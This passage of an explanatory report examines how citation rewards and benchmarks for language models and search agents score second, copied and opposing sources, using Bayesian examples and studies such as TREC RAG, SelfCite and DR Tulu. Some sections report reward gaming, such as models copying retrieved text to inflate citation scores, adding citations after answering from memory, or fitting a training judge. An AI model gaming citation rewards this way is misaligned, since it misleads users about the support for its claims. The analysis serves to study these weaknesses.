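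Citing C alongside A and B would probably reduce the reward for the unqualified claim. Including C in the cited text makes the claim less likely, and deleting C removes a reason to doubt it. Citing C would have the opposite effect for a balanced sentence, since the model could hardly report the larger trial without C. But SelfCite changes only the citations, not the wording, so it cannot turn an unqualified claim into a balanced one.

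The deletion test also comes closer than an entailment check to measuring whether the model relied on a source. In Wallat and colleagues' Berlin example, deleting the passage may barely change the probability of the answer, so the passage would earn only a small reward even though it fully supports the sentence.

Chuang and colleagues first had a model with eight billion parameters generate ten lists of citations for each statement, many of them duplicates, and kept the list with the highest reward. They then trained the model on pairs of answers with identical statements, teaching it to prefer the selected citations to its original ones. On a benchmark of questions about long documents, training raised the average citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.9, and adding selection after training raised it to 79.1. GPT-4o judged the citations in this test, so the gain did not come from grading the model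 by its own reward.

The selected citations were somewhat longer than the originals, and Chuang and colleagues feared that the model would learn to cite more text instead of better text. When an original answer cited less than the selected one, they added random nearby sentences to its citations so that length alone would not identify the preferred answer. They also excluded most selections of more than 384 tokens (words or pieces of words). Even so, the average citation grew from 83.5 to 105.7 tokens after training. This is consistent with a reward that rises with additional supporting text, but the extra text may be neighbouring sentences from the same source, which would not be corroboration.

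### When the judge reads only the first citation

Some evaluations never examine the second source. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US standards agency NIST, evaluates research teams' submissions on common tasks. In its 2024 track on answering questions from retrieved text, a system could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but assessors judged only the first, according to *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025). Reading every cited passage would have been too expensive, so the organisers chose to cover more questions instead.

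The assessors gave full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Weighted precision is the sum of these weights divided by the number of judged citations, and weighted recall is the same sum divided by the number of sentences. With at most one judged citation per sentence, the two scores differ only when some sentences have no citation.

Thakur and colleagues write that precision penalises excessive citation, but under this procedure the second to twentieth passages cannot affect either score. For "S shortens colds", a system that cites A first gets full marks whether it adds B, B2, C or nothing. If it cites C first and A second, it gets zero. The scale has no grade for contradiction, and it defines "no support" as a completely irrelevant passage, which does not fit a trial of the same supplement.

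The collection of texts also makes sources harder to count. The organisers removed about one million near-duplicates from 12 million documents by looking for shared runs of text. That would catch a copy of A on another website, but probably not a rewrite such as B2. They then cut the documents into ten-sentence passages, starting a new one every five sentences. Neighbouring passages therefore share half their text, and a sentence that cites both cites that half twice.

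Even when judging a single passage, human assessors working from scratch and GPT-4o gave the same grade in only 56% of 6,742 cases. GPT-4o chose "no support" 1,211 times, while the humans chose it 2,338 times. Another person who reviewed a sample of the disagreements agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessor, so GPT-4o's more generous grades were not always mistakes. Still, a difference of a few points between two systems may reflect the choice of judge as much as the quality of the citations.

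The 2025 track kept the same grades and again judged only the first or highest-ranked citation (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). A separate completeness score could give a system some reason to report passage C. Language models extract key pieces of information, called nuggets, from the relevant documents and mark the essential ones as vital. The score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully covers.

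If "a larger trial found no effect" became a vital nugget, an answer that omitted it would lose marks. Passage B would be less likely to earn any, because a model merges nuggets to remove redundancy and could easily combine the results of A and B into one. The evaluation Upadhyay and colleagues describe can therefore reward an opposing finding through completeness, but its support score counts only the first source.

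### Which rules penalise, ignore or pay for a second source?

When A already fully supports a claim, Think&Cite's rule, as printed, penalises adding B. Adding B does not change the ALCE score, the redefined precision or the TREC support scores. SelfCite rewards adding B, but only if B is already in the model's input. This order changes when B supports only part of a sentence, as the middle column shows.

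| Rule | B joins A for "S shortens colds" | B joins A and D for the two-part sentence | C joins A for "S shortens colds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think&Cite, as printed | F1 falls from 1 to 0 | F1 falls from 1 to 1/2 | F1 falls to 2/3 or 0 |
| ALCE | No change | Precision falls from 1 to 1/3 | Precision falls to 1/2 or 0 |
| Redefined precision, following the text | No change | No change | Precision falls to 1/2 |
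| TREC support, with A cited first | No change | No change | No change |
| SelfCite, with all passages in the input | Probably rises | Probably rises | Probably falls |

Replacing B with B2 would leave the table almost unchanged, because none of these formulas includes where a passage got its information. A developer could encourage a model to cite a second source by adding up points for each supporting citation, as some training rewards do. But that would reward citing B2 as much as citing B, and a news rewrite like B2 is often easier to find than a separate trial like B.

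## How much evidence is one supporting citation?

A formula that pays nothing for a second source is a problem only if that source would have told the reader something. Probability theory gives a way to work out how much. The key quantity is the likelihood ratio, which compares the chance that a source would assert a claim if the claim were true with the chance that it would do so if the claim were false:

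likelihood ratio = P(source asserts the claim, if true) / P(source asserts the claim, if false)

A page that would make the claim whether or not it was true has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence for the claim, even if it fully supports the sentence that cites it. Citation scores measure whether the page asserts the claim but not this ratio.

### One source, two sources and a copy

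The figures below are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that supplement S does or does not shorten colds, which is a prior probability of 0.5. Any one source asserts that S works with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

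The odds start at 1 to 1. Passage A, the favourable trial, raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. If passage B, the separate trial, is independent of A, it also has a ratio of 4 and raises the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. The chance that the claim is false then falls from one in five to one in seventeen.

Now suppose B is instead a source that copies A nine times in ten and otherwise reaches its own conclusion. Once A has asserted the claim, this source will assert it with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 if the claim is true, and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 if it is false. The ratio is only 1.07, so its agreement raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.80 to 0.81. The news rewrite B2 is at best a source of this kind. Disagreement from such a source, however, would count in full, because it can disagree with A only when it has worked independently. It would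 bring the probability back to 0.50.

Many sources are only partly independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote a standard formula for measurements whose errors are normally distributed with the same spread. If ρ is the correlation between any two errors, k sources are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

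Language models can give copied reports too much weight or too little. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed four models false claims about invented people. Phi4, a small open model, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% after one report, and three copies made no significant difference. But when Gemini was told in a note that the three copies came from one wire story, it accepted none of the claims, although the copies were still as much evidence as the single report.

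Shao, Rezaei and Kamali found a similar overcorrection in newer models. They told models to count each source once and tested them on simulated reports, for which the correct probability can be calculated. Counting each source once is exactly right only for pure copies, but in some cases reports with the same source label had independent errors, so each one provided new evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 of these cases, which moved their answers further from the correct probabilities.

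### What a search for support leaves out

The figure of 0.80 applies only if the reader came across passage A without selecting it for its content. A system looking for a supporting citation may instead keep searching until it finds one.

Suppose ten independent sources have addressed the claim. If S does not work, the chance that none of them says it does is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the chance that at least one makes the false claim is about 0.89. If S works, at least one is almost certain to say so. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1/0.89, or 1.12. Learning only that a search found a supporting source raises the probability that S works from 0.50 to 0.53.

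If the reader learns that only two of the ten assert the claim, each of those two multiplies the odds by 4, and each of the other eight multiplies them by 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The odds fall to 1 to 4,096, a probability of about 0.0002. An answer that cited the two and left out the eight could still get full marks for support.

| What the reader learns | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| One source, chosen without regard to its content, asserts the claim | 0.80 |
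| A second source, which copies the first nine times in ten, also asserts it | 0.81 |
| Two independent sources, chosen in the same way, assert it | 0.94 |
| At least one of ten independent sources asserts it | 0.53 |
| At least two of the ten assert it | 0.62 |
| Exactly two of the ten assert it | 0.0002 |

This problem remains even when the sources are independent. Two independent supporting sources give a claim a 0.94 probability of being true if nobody selected them for agreeing, but only 0.62 if all we know is that at least two of the ten sources in a search supported it. The independence check by Zhao and colleagues would not correct for this by itself, because its instructions limit the judge to the cited sources and leave out the rest of the search results.

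A record of the search would restore much of the missing information. If the supporting page was the first the agent opened, the probability is 0.80 again. If it was the third, after two pages that addressed the question without making the claim, the probability is 0.20.

These results depend on several assumptions, and the figure of 0.0002 is especially fragile. It treats a source that doesn't assert the claim as evidence against it, which makes sense for ten trials of S but not for ten web pages about colds, most of which would never mention S. Suppose a page asserts the claim with probability 0.08 if it is true and 0.02 if it is false. A supporting page still has a ratio of 4, but a page that doesn't assert the claim is now only very weak evidence against it. Two supporting pages out of ten give a probability of 0.91, and at least one out of ten gives 0.76. The selection effect returns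 when the search is wider, and at least one supporting page out of a hundred gives only 0.54.

The result also depends on whether the sources are independent. If all ten were copies of one page, searching through them could not favor a supporting page, and finding support would again raise the claim's probability to 0.80. The prior matters too, since a surprising claim that starts at 0.10 reaches only 0.31 after one supporting source and 0.64 after two independent ones.

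Some evidence suggests that ignoring dissent causes overconfidence in practice. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) examined TruthFinder, an earlier program for choosing among conflicting websites. It calculated the chance that at least one of the sites giving a value was right, and ignored sites that gave other values. One version estimated that 46 online bookshops were right about a book's authors 91% of the time on average, but a check against book covers put the figure at 54%. A method that counted dissent estimated 61% when it accounted for copying and 62% when it didn't. Ignoring dissent therefore probably caused more of the error than ignoring copying.

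### Is varied evidence always better?

Philosophers of science have long debated the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than similar evidence, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found exceptions to it. In their model, an instrument is reliable with probability r, in which case it is always right. An unreliable instrument gives a positive result with probability a, whatever the truth. Positive results from two independent instruments provide more evidence than two positive results from one instrument only if:

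2 × (1 − a) × (1 − r) < 1

Using two instruments protects against a fault in one of them. But a repeated positive result from one instrument also suggests that the instrument works, especially if a faulty one would rarely give positive results. Suppose the instruments directly test a claim that has a prior probability of 0.5. Each instrument has a 0.3 chance of being reliable (r), and an unreliable one gives a positive result with probability 0.1 whether or not the claim is true (a). Two positive results then raise the claim's probability to 0.978 if they come from the same instrument, and to 0.965 if they come from different ones.

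The sources in the supplement example correspond to r = 0.6 and a = 0.5, values at which an independent source raises the probability more than a second result from the same team. A second favourable trial by the team behind A would raise it from 0.80 to 0.875, while B would raise it to 0.94. Even where the thesis fails, the model gives no reason to cite B2, because the second result in the model is a new measurement and B2 only repeats an old one.

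Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to treating an unreliable source as random, because a badly designed trial may well produce the same error each time. If unreliable sources have a fixed bias instead, a second report on the same point from the same source adds nothing, and fully independent sources always do better than a fully shared one.

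However, Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that biased sources create another kind of exception when reports test different consequences of a hypothesis. We can apply their figures to the hypothesis that S fights viruses in general. Suppose each of two effects, shorter colds and shorter flu, has a 33% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. A laboratory has a 75% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one has a 33% chance of being biased towards positive results.

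A positive report on colds raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. A second report on colds from the same laboratory leaves it at 0.79, but a positive report on flu from that laboratory lowers it to 0.67. Even if S did fight viruses, it would be unlikely to work against both colds and flu, so a biased laboratory becomes the more likely explanation for the reports.

Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". In the worst case, more variety increased confirmation in about three-quarters of the combinations they examined, but they warn that these shares are not probabilities, because some combinations may be much more common than others. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) adds that both earlier models make a strong simplification by treating an unreliable source as completely uninformative.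 For citations, the rule of thumb still favours B over B2, because the exceptions all involve new reports rather than copies.

### Detecting copying from shared errors

Discounting copies requires a way to detect them. Dong and colleagues look for shared errors rather than agreement alone, because accurate sources agree even when neither copied the other. There is usually only one correct list of a book's authors but many possible incorrect ones, so two websites with the same mistake probably have a common origin.

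Their test compares two sites that list the same items:

1. Sort the items into those where the sites give the same true value, the same false value or different values.
2. Calculate the probability of each outcome if the sites are independent. This uses the error rate, ε, and the number of possible false values, n.
3. Calculate it again on the assumption that one site copies a share, c, of its values from the other.
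4. Divide the result of step 3 by the result of step 2 for each item. Multiply these ratios together, then multiply by the prior odds of copying.

The table applies the formulas with settings that the researchers used for online bookshops: ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8.

| Outcome for one item | If independent | If one site copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true value | (1 − ε)² = 0.64 | c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)² = 0.768 | 1.2 |
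| Same false value | ε²/n = 0.0004 | cε + (1 − c)ε²/n = 0.160 | 400 |
| Different values | 1 − 0.64 − 0.0004 = 0.3596 | (1 − c) × 0.3596 = 0.072 | 0.2 |

Suppose two shops list the same ten books and name the same author for eight of them, and the prior probability that one copied from the other is 20%. If all eight shared entries are correct, the probability of copying falls to 4%. If one of the eight is a shared mistake, it rises to 93%.

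The test requires knowing which values are true, but finding the true values requires knowing which sources copied. Dong and colleagues' program therefore estimates copying, holds a vote in which likely copies count for less, uses the winning values to estimate copying again, and repeats. If three sources agree, each pair has a 40% chance of involving copying, and c is 0.8, the three sources together count as about 2.1 votes instead of 3.

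In a small example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of them copy from a third. A majority vote gets three of the employers wrong. A program that checks for copying at first also flags the two independent sources, estimating a 0.87 probability of copying because they share three values. After the first vote identifies those values as true, the estimate drops to 0.18, while the program still flags the copiers. The program gets four employers right, and all five when it also gives more weight to accurate sources.

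The researchers then applied the method to 24,364 listings from 877 bookshops and checked 100 books against their covers. A simple vote found the correct authors for 71 books, discounting copies raised this to 83, and also accounting for each shop's accuracy raised it to 87. Popularity was a poor guide to quality, since a vote among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right for 58 books.

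The method is harder to use on citations. Two bookshops may share hundreds of entries, but two web pages about S may have only one relevant claim in common. That claim also has a yes-or-no answer, so there is only one way to be wrong. The paper's model excludes cases with a single false value, but applying its formula to one would give a shared error a ratio of about 4 instead of 400. Shared odd details, such as the same misprinted number of patients, would be more revealing. Even then, a shared error may have an innocent cause, such as both sites being out of date.

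Comparing the wording of pages can reveal copying even when the pages have few facts in common. Metales and colleagues compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. In a sample of the matched pairs, labelled with help from an AI assistant, most of the genuine copies were news-agency stories or articles shared by newspapers with the same owner. The true share of copied articles is probably higher, because the 200,000 articles were only about 28% of the full collection and many originals would have been missing.

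Rewording defeats this approach. The program caught 92% of reprints that the researchers had lightly edited, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had rewritten. The method based on shared errors has the same weakness when a program compares claims by their wording. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested that method as a filter for information that AI agents share. Agents never adopted claims copied verbatim, but they adopted reworded copies 65% of the time. A rewrite like B2 would therefore probably pass either check.

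### When one citation is enough

For many claims, one source is enough because its likelihood ratio is far higher than 4. Suppose the official text of a statute would state a 30-day limit with probability 0.999 if the law set one and 0.001 if it did not. Its ratio is 999, about the same as five independent sources with a ratio of 4 each. A company's annual filing can likewise settle what revenue the company reported. In the bookshop study, one book cover settled a question that shops often got wrong, even though each book had 19 listings on average. A blog post about the statute, or a shop's listing of the book, would give the reader more to read but almost no extra evidence.

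But a record has this authority only for certain claims. The filing establishes what the company reported, but a reader could still reasonably doubt that the accounts are accurate. A statute establishes its own wording, but a court may have interpreted it in an unexpected way.

Another defence is that a citation exists to let readers check a claim, not to prove it. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) quotes Liu, Zhang and Liang, who called verifiability a "prerequisite trait" of a trustworthy search engine that writes answers. One well-chosen passage can be enough for that check, and a reader who opens it can catch a misquotation. But the reader can't learn from it whether eight other sources failed to support the claim.

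Extra sources also take time to read, and each one adds less than the one before. In the illustration, the probability goes from 0.80 with one source to 0.94 with two, 0.985 with three and 0.996 with four. A second source is often worth reading, but a fourth may be worth reading only for a serious decision, such as whether to take a medicine. A copy takes about as long to read as an independent report but adds less evidence, so it is a poor use of time at any point.

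The case for relying on a single citation is weak when the evidence is spread across studies that may disagree, as with the trials of S, or when authorities disagree. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) found that handbooks from different institutions gave conflicting advice on transplant patients' questions. A system that retrieves one handbook can give a well-supported answer that another handbook contradicts.

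Breaking news is risky for a different reason, since many outlets may repeat one mistaken report before anyone checks it. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, give the example of an obituary of Steve Jobs that appeared while he was still alive. A single citation is also weak when the source has a stake in the claim. The manufacturer of S would probably say S works whether or not it does, so its page has a ratio close to 1, and shops that repeat its description add no evidence.

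## What changes when a model is trained on citation rewards?

Selecting answers by a citation score does not change the model, but it shows which kinds of answers score well. When Gao and colleagues kept the best of four ChatGPT answers by citation recall, recall on ASQA rose by 11 percentage points without any gain in correctness. On ELI5, which has more open-ended questions, recall rose from 51.1% to 69.3% and correctness went from 12.0% to 11.4%. Correctness here is the share of expected information that appears in the answer, so it would not reflect a fall in false statements.

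Human ratings roughly show how much of the gain came from using the same score to select and grade answers. For the ASQA answers that raters checked, selection raised recall by 8.6 percentage points according to the automatic score, but by 4.6 points according to the raters. For ELI5, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points. Picking the highest-scoring of four answers tends to favour those that the scoring program overrates. Training on such a score can have the same effect, because it makes overrated answers more likely.

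### Paying for each sentence and each citation

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, turned ALCE's scores into a training signal. They started with LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, and first taught it to imitate cited answers written by ChatGPT. The model then answered questions from five retrieved passages, and each answer earned or lost points in three ways:

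- 0.2 for each expected piece of information in the answer, and −0.2 for each missing one
- 0.2 for each sentence that its cited passages support, and −0.2 for each other sentence
- 0.2 for each citation that counts as relevant under ALCE's precision rule, and −0.2 for each other citation

ALCE averages these judgements, but Huang and colleagues add them up, which changes the value of a second source. The table applies the two citation terms to the passages about supplement S (B2 is the rewrite of A, and C is the opposing trial).

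| Sentence | Cited passages | Points from the citation terms |
|---|---|---|
| S shortens colds. | A | 0.4 |
| S shortens colds. | A and B | 0.6 |
| S shortens colds. | A and B2 | 0.6 |
| S shortens colds. | A and C, if the entailment model still accepts the claim | 0.2 |
| S shortens colds. | A and C, if it rejects the claim | −0.6 |
| One trial found an effect, a larger one did not. | A and C | 0.6 |

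Adding B did not change the score under ALCE's averages. Here it adds another 0.2 to the reward, but adding the rewrite does too, so a copy is rewarded as much as a corroborating source. Citing C for the unqualified claim lowers the reward by at least 0.2.

The model can earn points for citing C by writing a separate sentence about its finding. For example, it earns 0.8 by writing "One trial found that S shortens colds", citing A, and then "A larger trial found no effect", citing C. But it would also earn 0.8 by stating the favourable result twice in different words, citing A the first time and B2 the second. The model could not search, so it could cite C only if the retriever had included it among the five passages.

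A reward that adds up points might seem to encourage long answers, but an unsupported sentence loses points. If the model has a probability *p* of supporting an extra sentence with one citation, the expected gain is:

0.4 × p − 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 × (2p − 1)

This is positive only when *p* is above one half. Before the reward training, about half of the model's ELI5 sentences had support, so an extra sentence would have earned almost no reward on average.

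### Better support with almost the same accuracy

Huang and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, the model wrote two continuations after each sentence, a search kept the most promising partial answers, and the model then learned to imitate the best complete answer. The second stage was reinforcement learning, with each reward attached to the sentence or citation it applied to. They also tried giving the model a single combined reward for the whole answer.

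The test set was ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions not used in training. Support is the share of sentences that the citations back up. Factual precision is the share of claims that an automatic fact-checking method rates as true, and it was not one of the rewards.

| Model | Support | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, shown two examples | 19.6% | 82.8% |
| After imitating ChatGPT | 51.3% | 83.5% |
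| Both reward stages, one combined reward | 59.4% | 83.7% |
| Both reward stages, separate rewards | 66.1% | 83.8% |
| ChatGPT, shown two examples | 57.0% | 85.8% |

Reward training raised support from 51.3% to 66.1%, but factual precision only from 83.5% to 83.8%. The trained model overtook ChatGPT on support but remained two points behind it on factual precision. GopherCite had shown a gap between supported and true answers at a single point in time. These figures show that training can improve support without much change in factual precision.

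Factual precision was already high, so it had little room to improve. The source material may also have limited improvement, because the passages for ExpertQA came from a large web collection that Huang and colleagues describe as noisy and biased. A sentence that repeats an error from a web page is supported by that page but still false.

Across the 2,169 questions, the model wrote 7,293 sentences before reward training and 6,256 after both stages. Multiplying these counts by the support figures gives roughly 3,700 supported sentences before and 4,100 after, while unsupported sentences fell from about 3,600 to 2,100. Much of the improvement therefore came from leaving out unsupported sentences. Since factual precision hardly changed, the missing sentences were probably about as accurate as those that remained. Readers still benefit because they can check more of the answer.

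### What happens without one of the rewards

Huang and colleagues also ran the first stage of training without some of the rewards. They used a separate model for each dataset. One of the datasets, QAMPARI, has questions that ask for lists, such as the films a particular actor appeared in.

| Rewards used | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation recall | QAMPARI correctness | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation recall |
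|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after imitating ChatGPT) | 34.8 | 69.3 | 17.7 | 12.8 | 49.4 |
| All three | 40.2 | 77.7 | 17.5 | 11.9 | 61.3 |
| Correctness only | 41.3 | 49.5 | 23.1 | 13.6 | 41.1 |
| Citations only | 39.8 | 79.4 | 12.6 | 11.2 | 62.9 |

Training for correctness alone made the citations worse. Training for citations alone raised correctness by five points on ASQA, but lowered it by five on QAMPARI and slightly on ELI5.

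The quality of the retrieved passages may explain this pattern. The five passages contained 58% of the expected answers on ASQA, 21% on QAMPARI and 9% on ELI5. A citation reward encourages a model to stay close to its passages. This helps when they contain the answer, but when they don't, the model loses points for stating something true that it learned elsewhere. If this explanation is right, a citation reward makes answers more accurate only to the extent that the search has found good evidence.

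These scores are averages and percentages, so they don't show whether the model learned to add a second citation for the extra 0.2. Huang and colleagues inspected 30 answers from the final model for citation errors. About a third of the errors were citations to irrelevant passages, despite the penalty for them. For example, when asked what spin is in quantum mechanics, the model explained that an electron can be in a "spin up" or "spin down" state and cited two passages, but none of the five passages it had been given mentions these states. The model had apparently answered from memory and added the citations afterwards. Most of the other errors were misreadings, such as mistaking an album's title for a band's name.

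### DR Tulu's citation reward

DR Tulu, the deep research agent built by Shao and colleagues, chooses its own searches, so a reward could affect which sources it finds as well as which ones it cites. Its citation reward, outlined earlier, turns the judge model's verdicts on each claim's snippets into two ratings:

- r = 1 if the snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partially support it and 0 if they do not
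- p = 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not

An uncited claim gets p = 1. It also gets r = 1 if the judge decides that it needs no citation, and r = 0 otherwise. A program then combines the ratings into one score per claim:

F1 = 2 × r × p / (r + p), or 0 if both ratings are 0

The final reward is then:

citation reward = 0.6 × (average F1) + 0.4 × (share of cited identifiers that are valid)

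An identifier is valid if it belongs to a snippet that the search tools returned. This part of the reward discourages invented citations, but the model receives it whether or not the snippet supports the claim.

An agent that claims "S shortens colds" and cites A earns the full reward of 1. Adding B or B2 leaves the reward at 1 because the judge has already given the claim its highest rating. If the agent cites A and C and the judge finds only partial support, F1 is 2/3 and the reward is 0.8. If the judge finds no support but considers the snippets relevant, the reward is 0.4. An answer that reports both trials accurately can still earn 1.

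The reward therefore does not depend on corroboration, whereas the one used by Huang and colleagues gives credit for apparent corroboration without checking that it is real. DR Tulu's version may also be less likely to penalize padding. The judge rates relevance once for all the snippets cited for a claim, so it could overlook an unrelated snippet next to A. ALCE's rule tests each citation separately and would mark that snippet as irrelevant.

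### Turning the citation reward off

During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision rose from 65.3% to 90.5% and its citation recall from 51.6% to 71.6% on SQAv2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. But the agent was also learning from rubrics and from small rewards for searching and for correct formatting, so these gains do not measure the effect of the citation reward alone.

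Shao and colleagues tested the citation reward's contribution by making two copies of the model after 650 training steps. They trained one copy with the reward and the other without it, both until step 1,300.

| Benchmark | With the citation reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA (scientific questions) | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| SQAv2 (scientific literature) | 86.4 | 86.7 |
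| DeepResearchBench (general reports) | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

The two copies performed about equally well, even on SQAv2, which includes citation quality in its score. Shao and colleagues conclude that the rubrics produced most of the improvement. That is reasonable for the period they tested, but both copies had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps. The comparison shows that continuing the reward added little, but it doesn't show how a model would behave if it had never received it.

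The main training run suggests that the reward still had a role. Shao and colleagues switched it off after step 650 because it had stopped improving results and the many calls to the judge model were slowing the training. The citing behaviour persisted without it, with citation precision of 88.6% and recall of 73.7% at step 1,900. Later in the run, citation performance began to drop, and they switched the reward back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000. The simplest explanation is that the rubrics did not fully maintain the citing behaviour that the earlier reward had reinforced, though a long run has other possible causes of decline, including periods when the search tool returned only errors.

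A version of the model that skipped the initial stage of imitating a stronger model earned the highest training reward but did far worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect that the training may have taught the model to satisfy the particular judge used in training, since the benchmarks used other judges and rubrics.

### What the rubrics can add

DR Tulu's rubrics change during training. At each step, the model writes eight answers to a question. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the searches behind them and the existing criteria, and can propose new criteria. A positive criterion describes a strength or a relevant finding that the existing rubric does not cover, and a negative one describes a fault. The program then drops any new criteria on which all eight answers score the same, and keeps up to five that separate the answers most clearly.

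This could create a reward for reporting passage C. If one of the eight attempts finds the larger trial, GPT-4.1 might add a criterion for mentioning it, and the other seven would lose marks. If none finds it, nothing in their searches would prompt GPT-4.1 to add that criterion. The incentive therefore arises only if the agent sometimes finds opposing evidence before it has been rewarded for doing so.

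Each question also has a permanent rubric, usually based on documents retrieved before training. The rubric can mention C even if the agent never finds it. But the language model that writes the rubric is told to use only the retrieved text. If the first ten results about supplement S all repeat trial A, the rubric may well require the answer to say that S works.

The rubrics bring facts into the reward, which a support check alone cannot do. Shao and colleagues found that 56% of the permanent criteria and 52% of the evolving ones stated a specific fact that the answer should contain, compared with 22% of criteria that a model wrote without searching. A model with search access rated the permanent and evolving criteria 97% and 100% accurate, respectively, compared with 94% for those written without searching. That model could also have relied on reports that repeat one another, so these figures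 don't test for independent corroboration.

Negative criteria can limit some ways of gaming the citation reward. Shao and colleagues give the example of an agent that copies retrieved text word for word to increase its citation precision, the same shortcut that earned almost perfect citation scores on ALCE. GPT-4.1 can detect this copying across several answers and add a penalty for it. It could in principle also detect that B2 is a rewrite of A, but its instructions do not include checking for shared origins. The judge that later applies the criteria receives only the question, the answer and one criterion at a time, so it could not check the sources.

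Balanced answers might also come from an earlier stage of training. Before reinforcement learning, DR Tulu imitated research sessions written mostly by GPT-5, which was instructed to acknowledge conflicts between sources and to say when the evidence was thin. If the finished agent mentions passage C, it may be following those examples rather than responding to a reward.

### Rewarding citations only when the answer is correct

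*Chaining the Evidence* combines citations with an answer key. The researchers trained search agents on artificial questions that require several steps and have one short answer. A simplified example would be "Where was the designer of the bridge that opened in 1931 born?" A language model breaks this into three statements:

1. Bridge X opened in 1931.
2. Person Y designed bridge X.
3. Person Y was born in place Z.

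A statement counts only if the response names the people or things in it, the cited pages support it, and it connects to the answer, Z, directly or through other supported statements. If the pages support statements 1 and 3 but not statement 2, nothing connects the bridge to the person's birthplace, so only statement 3 counts and the citation score is 1/3.

The score affects the reward only if the final answer is correct:

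reward = 0 if the answer is wrong
reward = 0.7 + 0.3 × (citation score / best citation score in the group) if it is correct

The group is the agent's other attempts at the same question. If the best of them scored 1, a correct answer with a citation score of 1/3 earns 0.8, and a correct answer with a complete chain earns 1. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations are, so this formula removes the gap between support and truth that appeared in GopherCite.

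The researchers compared this reward with one based only on the final answer. The table gives the accuracy of their larger, 30-billion-parameter agent on four sets of difficult search questions. The agent could use twice as much text in these tests as it could during reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarded for the answer only | Rewarded for the answer and the evidence |
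|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 20.5 | 18.9 | 24.8 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 24.7 | 26.1 | 33.3 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 54.3 | 52.0 | 57.7 |
| GAIA (text only) | 50.8 | 51.1 | 56.3 |

The evidence reward raised accuracy by five to seven points compared with the answer-only reward. With the same text limit as in training, the gains were two to four points. The smaller, four-billion-parameter agent also improved on all four benchmarks.

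According to *Chaining the Evidence*, an agent rewarded only for its answer can take shortcuts, such as finding a candidate that fits one part of the question and ignoring the rest, or guessing correctly without evidence. Requiring support for every statement gives it a reason to check the other parts. The paper also reports that agents trained this way verified their answers more rigorously. However, the reward also gives credit for naming the intermediate people or things and for connecting the statements, so the comparison alone cannot show how much each requirement contributed.

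Of the rewards described so far, this one comes closest to making a model test a claim, because a wrong candidate will usually fail to match at least one statement. But the agent still earns its points by finding support for each statement, and it gets nothing extra for looking for a second person who fits the description or confirming the date of the bridge in an independent record. The judge reads all the cited pages together, so one supporting page is enough for each statement, and more pages help only if they cover a statement the others miss. The researchers count at most 20 cited pages per answer to stop agents from collecting points by citing everything they find.

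The formula also requires a question with a known answer. A developer could use it to train an agent on when a bridge was built, but not on whether S shortens colds if experts still disagree. *Chaining the Evidence* reports that the trained agents also performed well on open-ended research tasks, so some of the habit may carry over to questions without known answers.

### Did training change the number of independent or opposing sources?

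These studies mainly report results on support, correct answers, factual precision and performance against rubrics. A support score would not reveal whether an agent had switched from citing independent trials to citing copies, or had begun to omit more opposing evidence. To detect these changes, researchers would need to trace the origins of the cited sources and compare the opposing evidence the agent found with what it reported, both before and after training.

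Shao and colleagues come closest with a measure called "Evidence Synthesis". They wrote 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, based on a dataset compiled by experts. A judge model checked whether each answer said how several sources relate to one another, for example by building on or contradicting each other. An answer could therefore get credit for reporting a conflict, but a single such statement is enough, and the sources don't have to be independent.

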